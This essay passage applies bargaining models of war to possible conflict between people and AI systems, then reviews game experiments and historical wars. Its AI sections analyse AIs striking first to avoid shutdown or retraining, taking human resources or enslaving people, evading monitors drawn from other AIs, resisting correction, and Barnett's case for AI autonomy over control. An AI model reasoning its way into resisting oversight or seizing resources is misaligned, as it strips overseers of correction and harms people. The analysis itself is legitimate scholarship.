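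If the village needs 10 percent of its harvest to survive, it would starve under any deal the raiders would offer, so it does better to fight for its 5 percent chance of winning. To get a deal it could survive on, it would have to make war more damaging to the raiders. If they lost the equivalent of 6 percent of the harvest by fighting, instead of 2, they would leave the village up to 11 percent.

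### Would people and AI systems fight?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies these ideas to people and AI systems in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AI systems that have roughly human levels of power, can plan strategically and have goals that conflict with people's. He argues that the two sides would be especially likely to disagree about their odds of winning a war and to be unable to rely on each other's promises, both familiar obstacles to a peaceful deal.

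The odds in a war between humans and AIs would be hard to judge. There has never been such a war, nobody can convert a score on an AI test into a chance of victory, and biological weapons may be useless against software. Goldstein recognises that this uncertainty alone would not make the two sides disagree about the odds, because both might be uncertain in the same way. But they may analyse evidence very differently, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may not seriously consider that it could win.

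The balance of power could also shift quickly. AI systems tend to become more capable as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may eventually improve themselves. People would have reason to doubt that an AI would keep today's bargain once it became stronger. Some of the likely disputes are themselves about power, since an AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and one that wins the right to improve itself becomes stronger.

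Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human armies can hold back at boundaries that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, so people would have nothing comparable to spare in return for the safety of their own cities. This is a stronger reason to think a war would be terrible than to think one would happen, because two sides that foresaw total war would expect higher costs, and this would widen the range of deals that both preferred to fighting.

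Goldstein's proposals include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and giving AI systems a physical territory, perhaps in Antarctica. The analysis applies only to AIs in a middle range of power. An AI that could defeat people while losing almost nothing would have little reason to bargain.

### Replacing one big fight with many small trades

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a legal way out. The law currently treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system that pursues the wrong goals. A capable system therefore has reason to strike first, and people have reason to fear that it will. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, with people's payoff first in each cell:

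| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| People attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to fight wouldn't help either, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

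Courts could enforce smaller contracts, however. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Without enforcement, a buyer and seller in their model face the same payoffs as Bill and Rose did with their caps, and neither delivers. If courts enforce the contract, both deliver and each gains 3 per exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

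This calculation gives later exchanges the same weight as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges required, but with heavy discounting no number would be enough. If each exchange is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. An agent that makes 1,000 exchanges a year could meet this condition while valuing next year at only 55 percent of this year, but one that makes ten would have to value next year at more than 99 percent of this year. Frequent trade is therefore much better at keeping the peace than infrequent trade.

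Even frequent trade only turns the game into a stag hunt, in which both sides attacking is still an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would itself be evidence that people meant to stay peaceful.

Their most important assumption is that the gains from trade keep growing while the prize for a successful attack stays at 5,000. If the winner could use the captured resources to make everything it would otherwise have bought, the prize would grow too, and a patient agent might do better by attacking.

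The argument also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that they may, even when AI systems are better than people at every task. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Betty has what economists call a comparative advantage.

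An AI that wanted to find prime numbers and was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people do not need chips to live. If it were short of energy instead, it would do better to maintain the servers itself and take the energy that people need. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most powerful systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and may run no risk by attacking them.

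### When a strong agent limits what it takes

An agent that nobody can punish may still have reason not to take everything. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) imagines an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips, cares nothing for people and can seize whatever they produce. If it takes all their zinc, they have little reason to produce more.

Suppose seizing everything would bring the AI 100 this year but only 20 in each later year, while a moderate tax would bring it 60 every year. Taxing is worth 60/(1 − *δ*) in total and seizing is worth 100 + 20*δ*/(1 − *δ*), so the AI prefers to tax if *δ* is at least 1/2. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough, since it has no natural lifespan. An AI designed to care only about the near future, as some researchers have proposed for safety, could therefore be more predatory.

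People do better in Thompson's model if they can move to a rival AI that takes less, because the first AI then has to limit its demands to keep them. They may have some bargaining power even with an AI that will deal with them only once. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if people mine only enough for themselves, it may pay them in advance to mine more.

In that last case, the AI can steal zinc but cannot force people to mine it. Thompson accepts that a dominant AI might enslave people, but argues that it would then keep them healthy and avoid pointless cruelty, because their health and treatment would affect their output.

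These results depend on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson suggests that if it didn't, people might still pay it to limit harmful side effects such as pollution. But to pay it, they would need to own something it wanted, and by assumption it has no use for their resources.

### How long does exchange protect the weaker side?

Mohseni asks when an agreement would leave people better off than they were before AI. Suppose an AI can produce a fraction *θ* of its full output without people's help, and people can destroy a further fraction *γ* if bargaining fails.

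1. Without a deal, the AI gets *θ* − *γ*.
2. With a deal that gives people a share *x* of the resources and secures their full cooperation, it gets 1 − *x*.
3. If it cares only about its own output, it will accept the deal only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

People's leverage therefore comes from the AI's dependence on them (1 − *θ*) and the losses they can inflict (*γ*). If the AI could produce 95 percent of its output alone and people could destroy another 2 percent, it would leave them at most 7 percent. That would be too little if they needed 10 percent to be as well off as before, but it could be enough if new technology let them live equally well on 5 percent.

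Threats become less effective as the AI's output grows. Destroying 2 units out of 100 is a loss of 2 percent, but if output rises to 10,000 and people can still destroy only 2 units, the loss is 0.02 percent. Salib and Goldstein mention that a "dead hand" system, which would destroy resources valuable to the AI if it took over, could preserve this kind of leverage. To stay effective, the damage it could do would have to grow with the AI's output.

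The AI's dependence on people does not guarantee them good terms either. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A comparative advantage may also be worth too little to live on. Alice will pay Betty at most $500 for the tax return, which won't support Betty if she needs $600. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

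The conclusion that exchange will eventually fail depends on the assumption that more capable AI systems will need people less and be less vulnerable to them. Mohseni gives reasons for this assumption but does not derive it from the model. If new tasks for people keep appearing, AI systems may never become fully independent of them.

If people lose their leverage, they have to depend on the AI's concern for them. Suppose the AI can choose the terms, and puts weight *α* on people's payoff and 1 − *α* on its own goal. If a unit of resources would add 1 to people's payoff or 9 to the AI's goal, the AI will leave it to them only if *α* is above 0.9. If the AI learns to get 99 out of the same unit, *α* has to be above 0.99. These figures depend on the units chosen for each side's payoff, but for any fixed choice, the required *α* approaches 1 if the AI's gain from each unit of resources keeps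 growing.

Competition between AI systems could also remove those that care about people. Suppose caring systems leave 10 percent of their resources to people, uncaring ones leave nothing, and systems multiply in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and take 15 percent of their resources, the expected penalty is 7.5 percent, which is less than the 10 percent that caring systems give up, so uncaring systems spread. Catching 80 percent would raise the penalty to 12 percent and stop the spread. But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, this works only while fewer than about 17 percent of the population is uncaring. Above that share, too few monitors do their job to keep the expected penalty above 10 percent.

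Laws might protect people after they lose their leverage, but Mohseni replies that someone would have to enforce those laws against the AI. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that AI's concern for them instead.

### Ends that can be satisfied

The required weight approaches 1 only if the AI's end is insatiable, meaning that more resources always help it significantly. A strong agent with a satiable end eventually has enough, which can make a large difference to a weak neighbour even if the agent has no concern for it.

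Suppose the raiders want only 60 percent of the harvest and have no use for the rest. They still have a 95 percent chance of winning, and their losses from war would still equal 2 percent of the value of getting all they want. War is therefore worth 0.93 to them, while a guaranteed 60 percent of the harvest is worth 1. They would settle for as little as 56 percent, because that gives them 93 percent of what they want. The village can now keep up to 44 percent instead of 7, and under Nash's rule it gets 40 instead of 5.

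In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) is more hopeful about AI systems with different goals. Barnett expects some of them to seek autonomy, and proposes granting them legal freedoms instead of relying only on control. They could then pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive people. As Mohseni describes Barnett's position, an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, and people who care only about what they consume need few resources to be satisfied.

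Thompson's AI has a reason to keep people productive, but the same reason could lead it to enslave them. An AI that needed nothing from people would have no reason to force them to work, and might leave them alone. Barnett also objects to the assumption that preventing human disempowerment is obviously the overriding goal. Barnett's 2025 follow-up, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, argues that legal autonomy for AI systems has moral value beyond its practical benefits to people.

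Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if an AI could get all it wanted without touching what they have. But an AI with an insatiable end would want their land, energy and materials, however rich it already was. It might get them without a war, by outbidding people. Economic growth makes people cheaper to support but does not give an uncaring AI a reason to support them. It helps more if the AI cares a little about people. A moderate weight on their payoff may be enough if their use of resources becomes more productive as fast as the AI's does.

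It may be hard to tell whether an end is satiable. An agent that wants only 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it has made them. If even one of an agent's several ends is insatiable, the agent has some use for any leftover resources, though it may not want them enough to risk a fight.

In another version of Mohseni's model, people value the ability to correct the AI as well as consumption. This ability threatens the AI's goal, even a modest one, because people might use it to change that goal. The AI will accept their oversight only if it cares enough about them to run that risk, and the more likely they are to correct it, the more it has to care.

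## Do experiments and real wars bear the theory out?

The results about threats, promises and shares come from models, which can be mathematically correct without describing how anyone behaves. To test how well the models fit, researchers have paid students to play small versions of the games and have studied the records of real wars.

### Does a longer future lead to more fighting?

To test their prediction that armed rivals fight more when the future matters more to them, McBride and Skaperdas recruited 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students played for 100 points a round, and each chose to "split" or "flip". If both split, each received 50 points and paid a fee of 30, representing the cost of weapons, so each kept 20 in every round. If either flipped, 30 points were lost and a random draw gave the remaining 70 to one student. After fees, the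 winner gained 40 points in that round and the loser lost 30. In any later round, the winner received all 100 points without paying a fee, and the loser received nothing.

The students chose only once per match, knowing whether the chance of each further round was 0, 50 or 75 percent. Flipping was worth an average of 5 points in the first round and 50 in each later one, while splitting was worth 20 in every round. Flipping therefore gave a higher average total whenever the chance of another round was above one in three.

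| Chance of another round | Splitting is worth | Flipping is worth | Choices to flip | Matches ending in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

Students chose to flip more than twice as often when there might be another round, as McBride and Skaperdas had predicted. But they still chose to split about a third of the time when flipping was worth nearly twice as much. Some may have disliked the risk of losing 30 points, and others may not have understood the game. Afterwards, 52 students said they had been more likely to flip when another round was more likely, and explained why. Two-thirds of them had flipped more often at both nonzero probabilities of another round than at zero, compared with a fifth of the other 20 students.

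The experiment left out much of what makes conflict difficult. A single flip was enough to start a fight, so nobody had to guess what their partner would do, and the split was fixed and even, so there was nothing to bargain over. In the earlier experiment in Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), players bargained through ultimatums, and one side could expect its position to weaken. War was again more common when further rounds were more likely.

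The effect depends on what happens to the loser. In the experiment in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden, 2014), players could produce resources or take them from each other, and they fought less when they met repeatedly. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a lot of early conflict. To stop, players had to make themselves vulnerable and not take the resources of opponents they had defeated. *The Costs of Conflict*, which built on McBride and Skaperdas's design, argues that cooperation is also more likely if weapons make a fight more destructive. The fixed loss of 30 points leaves this out.

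### Paying a rival not to fight

If promises are binding, a side should be able to buy off its rival for about what the rival expects from fighting. Kimbrough and Sheremeta tested this in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (2013) with 104 students at a private American university. Two students competed for 60 points by spending points of their own, and each student's chance of winning was their share of the total spending. In equilibrium, each spends 15 points and has an even chance of winning 60, so each expects to gain 30 − 15 = 15 points.

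In the baseline treatment, the students could only compete. In the other two, one student could first offer the other a payment. In the binding treatment, a student who accepted the payment gave up any claim to the prize. In the non-binding treatment, that student could keep the payment and compete anyway. Players who care only about points should settle every binding case for 15 points, but offer nothing and always compete in the non-binding treatment.

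| Treatment | Contests avoided: predicted | Contests avoided: observed | Joint earnings: predicted | Joint earnings: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | – | – | 30 | 1.4 |
| Non-binding | 0% | 14% | 30 | 18.7 |
| Binding | 100% | 68% | 60 | 42.8 |

Binding deals prevented many more contests than non-binding ones, which is good evidence that commitment matters. The theory's exact predictions were much less accurate. Students without the option of a payment spent an average of 29.3 points each, almost twice the equilibrium amount, so each pair together spent nearly as much as the prize was worth. Even non-binding offers helped. Some students took the payment and kept to the deal when they could have earned more by breaking it, and many of those who competed spent less. Lower spending accounted for 61 percent of the gain over the baseline.

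It is harder to explain why students rejected about a third of the binding offers. The average rejected offer was 23.3 points, while students who competed in that treatment earned only about 3.5. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some enjoyed winning for its own sake. In earlier experiments, people had spent resources competing for a prize worth nothing. Others may have resented unequal offers, or resented that their partner had been chosen at random to propose. Students who made low offers also tended to reject offers when the roles were reversed, so some of them may have preferred a contest to a settlement.

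### What small stakes can show

Rejecting an offer cost these students little. On average, a student who turned one down gave up about 20 points, or 66 cents, but Kimbrough and Sheremeta paid out only five of the 30 rounds, picked at random, so the expected loss was about 11 cents. Someone may pay 11 cents to punish a mean offer and still accept a mean peace treaty to save a city. However, people who feel strongly about a real dispute may resist a settlement more than students do in a game about points.

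Researchers can change one condition in an experiment while keeping the others the same, but historians can't find two wars that differ only in whether one side's promise was enforceable. The students in the experiments also knew their exact payoffs and chances, which governments almost never do. But they decided alone, with their own winnings at stake, while leaders answer to rivals and voters and send other people to fight. The experiments with hypothetical peace deals, in which offers of money made moral absolutists angrier, suggest that some ends don't show up at all in a game played for points.

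### Britain and Germany, 1939–40

Powell used the start of the Second World War in Europe to argue that hidden information cannot explain every war. Some events of the 1930s fit the usual models, in which a side concedes too little only because it doesn't know what its opponent requires. After Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an eastward expansion but warned against hasty conclusions. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, much as a side would when looking for the smallest offer that would satisfy Germany.

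After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became surer of what Hitler wanted and less willing to allow it. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". A commitment problem would explain why better information made war more likely. A Germany that had conquered eastern Europe would have been stronger, and nobody could have made it keep a promise to stop there.

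But Hitler may have misjudged Britain, which had given way over Czechoslovakia and might have done so again over Poland. On 22 August 1939 he told his commanders that the West would probably not intervene. Three days later he ordered the invasion of Poland, but cancelled the order within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He told Göring that the delay was only to see whether he could "eliminate British intervention". On the eve of the actual attack, according to his army chief of staff, he still expected Britain and France to stay out.

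Powell accepts that this evidence fits an informational account, and doubts that Hitler would have put pressure on Poland that spring if he had known Britain would fight. Hitler had said in 1937 that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, so better information might have delayed the war by a few years. Powell thinks better information would not have prevented the war, because Germany attacked Britain in the summer of 1940 even though Britain was plainly refusing to give in.

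The events of 1940 seem weaker evidence than Powell takes them to be. France had already fallen, so attacking Britain was a much better gamble than it would have been a year earlier. Hitler also seems to have thought that Britain needed only "one more demonstration of our military might" before it gave in, so he may still have underestimated its resolve. Powell replies that it made sense to seek an easy British surrender whether or not Hitler was prepared to fight for one. That is true, but it means that Hitler's hopes of a surrender are consistent with both accounts. The case counts strongly against the idea that Britain fought because it didn't know what Hitler wanted, but it is less decisive about whether two fully informed governments would have fought.

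### Civil wars that last for years

Long wars are a more general problem for explanations based on hidden information, because fighting shows each side how strong and determined the other is. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. But 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only six lasted five years or more.

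The civil war figures come from work by Fearon. The published version, *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (Fearon 2004), counts 128 wars and estimates a median length of 7.1 years, allowing for wars still under way. Some wars between states raise the same difficulty. McBride and Skaperdas point to the First World War, which continued long after trench warfare had made it clear that neither side would win quickly.

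Fearon's explanation is a commitment problem. When an economic crisis or a struggle in the capital weakens a government, rebels in a distant region get a chance to fight. The government would like to offer them self-rule, but both sides know it will want to take this back once it recovers. In Fearon's model, the two sides can fight for years with little hope of victory, even though both would prefer certain deals. *Civil War Termination* (2013) adds that states that make peace with each other can usually still defend their share because they keep their armies, unlike rebels who disband.

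The model fits several patterns. Wars that grew out of coups or popular revolutions had a median length of 2.1 years, compared with 9 years for the rest. Fearon argues that a coup is a quick gamble because its leaders either win over the army or fail, and that they can't bargain with the ruler first because they would be arrested. Wars between a regional minority and settlers backed by the state tended to last especially long. The government in these wars is under constant pressure to let more settlers in, which makes its promises of self-rule even less believable.

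These patterns are weaker support than they seem, because Fearon built the model to explain them after sorting the wars by length and looking for what the long ones had in common. He writes that he should have set aside a random third or half of the cases to check the results.

A simple informational account predicts that a war becomes more likely to end as the sides learn more. In Fearon's data, civil wars became slightly less likely to end with each passing year, but this trend reversed once he controlled for other differences between the wars. Long wars may have been hard to end from the start, which would hide any effect of learning. New leaders and foreign backers can also create new uncertainty in an old war, though this explanation is less convincing when the fighting hardly changes for a decade.

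One might also expect deadlier wars to end sooner, but Fearon finds no such relationship once he controls for the kind of war. Without that control, the expected length falls from 15.1 years for wars that kill 500 people a year to 8.2 for those that kill 39,000, mostly because the long conflicts over settlers tend to be small.

### Leaders, errors and ideals

In 1995, Fearon focused on rational leaders who weighed the losses war would bring. He set aside explanations in which leaders are irrational, or enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Christopher Blattman of the University of Chicago includes both in *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* (2022), published by the Modern War Institute. He argues that wars happen when leaders are unaccountable, ideological, biased, uncertain or unreliable, meaning unable to make credible promises.

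Blattman finds all five in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Vladimir Putin did not have to give much weight to the lives of Russian soldiers, wanted national glory, and had advisers who were unwilling to tell him bad news. Nobody knew for sure how well either army would fight or how united the West would be. Ukraine was also acquiring drones and missiles and moving closer to Europe, so Russia may have thought it had to act before its advantage shrank. Blattman considers Putin's concentration of power the root cause. But he points out that Russia had for years got its way with other neighbours, such as Belarus, mostly without war, so Putin's power alone can't explain why this dispute led to war.

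Unaccountable leaders make other causes of war more dangerous. Suppose two countries dispute $100 with even odds, and a war would cost each country $20 but each leader only $2. Each leader will accept no less than $48, whereas a leader who bore the full $20 would accept $30. An even split still satisfies both. But if both leaders are slightly overconfident and put their own chance of victory at 53 percent, each wants at least $51, and no split satisfies both. Leaders who bore the full $20 could be far more overconfident and still accept an even split.

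But Blattman warns against blaming wars on errors too quickly. Many of the leaders whom historians often accuse of blundering shortsightedly into war in 1914 had handled earlier crises without a general war, including Austria's seizure of Bosnia in 1908 and the two Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. To find out whether bad judgement causes wars, researchers also have to look at how often badly judged crises end peacefully.

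Ideals can make a side refuse terms that it seems too weak to reject, as Ukraine did. The New York Journal of Books' review of *Why We Fight*, the book Blattman's article draws on, mentions peasants in El Salvador who fought landlords because they resented how they had been treated, not because they hoped for more land. This counts against theories in which people fight only for material gain, but not against a theory that allows agents to have any ends.

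The 2003 Iraq War led to a more direct dispute about rationality. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) argued that self-delusion among leaders in both Washington and Baghdad was a bigger obstacle to a settlement than secrets were. Lake also thought that bargaining theory neglected domestic interest groups and the cost of governing Iraq after the war, and called for a new theory based on how people actually behave. Debs and Monteiro replied that a strictly rationalist account could explain the invasion as a preventive war, fought under uncertainty about a possible shift in power. Lake answered on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that being able to construct a rational model of a war "does not make it the right model".

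Lake is right that a model can fit a war without explaining it. But the two accounts of Iraq differ on how leaders treated evidence, which researchers could check in the records. Rational leaders who feared a hidden weapons programme would have wanted accurate reports and changed their plans in response, while leaders who were deluding themselves would have sought out reports that agreed with them.

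### Could any evidence refute the theory?

When a leader rejects what looks like a good offer, a theorist can say that the leader valued glory, expected to win or didn't trust the other side. But observers usually infer these goals and beliefs from the decision to fight, so they can't use them as independent evidence of why the leader fought. The 80,000 Hours podcast presents Blattman's five causes of war, which include revenge and misperception, as models of when war can be "rational" for both sides. If all five count, it is hard to think of a war that wouldn't fit.

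In the laboratory, too, theorists can make almost any choices look consistent if they choose the ends after seeing the choices. McBride and Skaperdas note that students who didn't follow the predicted pattern were not necessarily irrational. One who always split might have wanted equal payoffs or hated risk, and one who flipped only when there would be no second round might have liked gambling but disliked very unequal results.

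Explanations based on private information are hard to rule out by logic alone, because in some bargaining games with private information, almost any behaviour is part of some equilibrium. Powell, who cites this mathematical result, thinks researchers may have to judge which explanation best suits a set of cases.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that rationalist theory implies that nobody can predict which disputes will lead to war. If a cause of war were visible beforehand, the two sides could usually take it into account in their bargaining. The remaining causes are mostly ones the leaders could not see, and researchers are unlikely to see them either. This would explain why researchers fail to predict particular wars, but it also means that those failures can't count against the theory.

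The theory is easier to test when it predicts how a change in conditions will affect many disputes. If promises become enforceable and nothing else changes, fights should become less common, as they did among the students in Kimbrough and Sheremeta's experiment. A longer future should increase fighting when the winner can remove the loser for good, and reduce it when the loser can retaliate later.

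Fey and Ramsay make another kind of prediction. They point out that conclusions drawn from one bargaining model may fail in a slightly different one, so theorists can easily blame the choice of model when the evidence contradicts their predictions. To avoid this, they look for results that hold in every equilibrium of a broad class of models. For example, if only the costs of war were hidden and these could be as low as zero, but determined states still regularly won better terms without any risk of war, their prediction about hidden costs would fail regardless of the order of offers in the model.

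Researchers can also measure ends separately. They could first see how much each student spends to win a worthless prize, then predict which students will reject good offers. If the two were unrelated, enjoyment of winning would be a poor explanation for the rejections. For wars, researchers could code how fast power was shifting, or how much a leader had to lose, without knowing whether the dispute turned violent. They would have to include disputes that did not become wars, like those over Bosnia in 1908 and Belarus more recently, because they cannot tell from wars alone whether shifting power makes war more likely.
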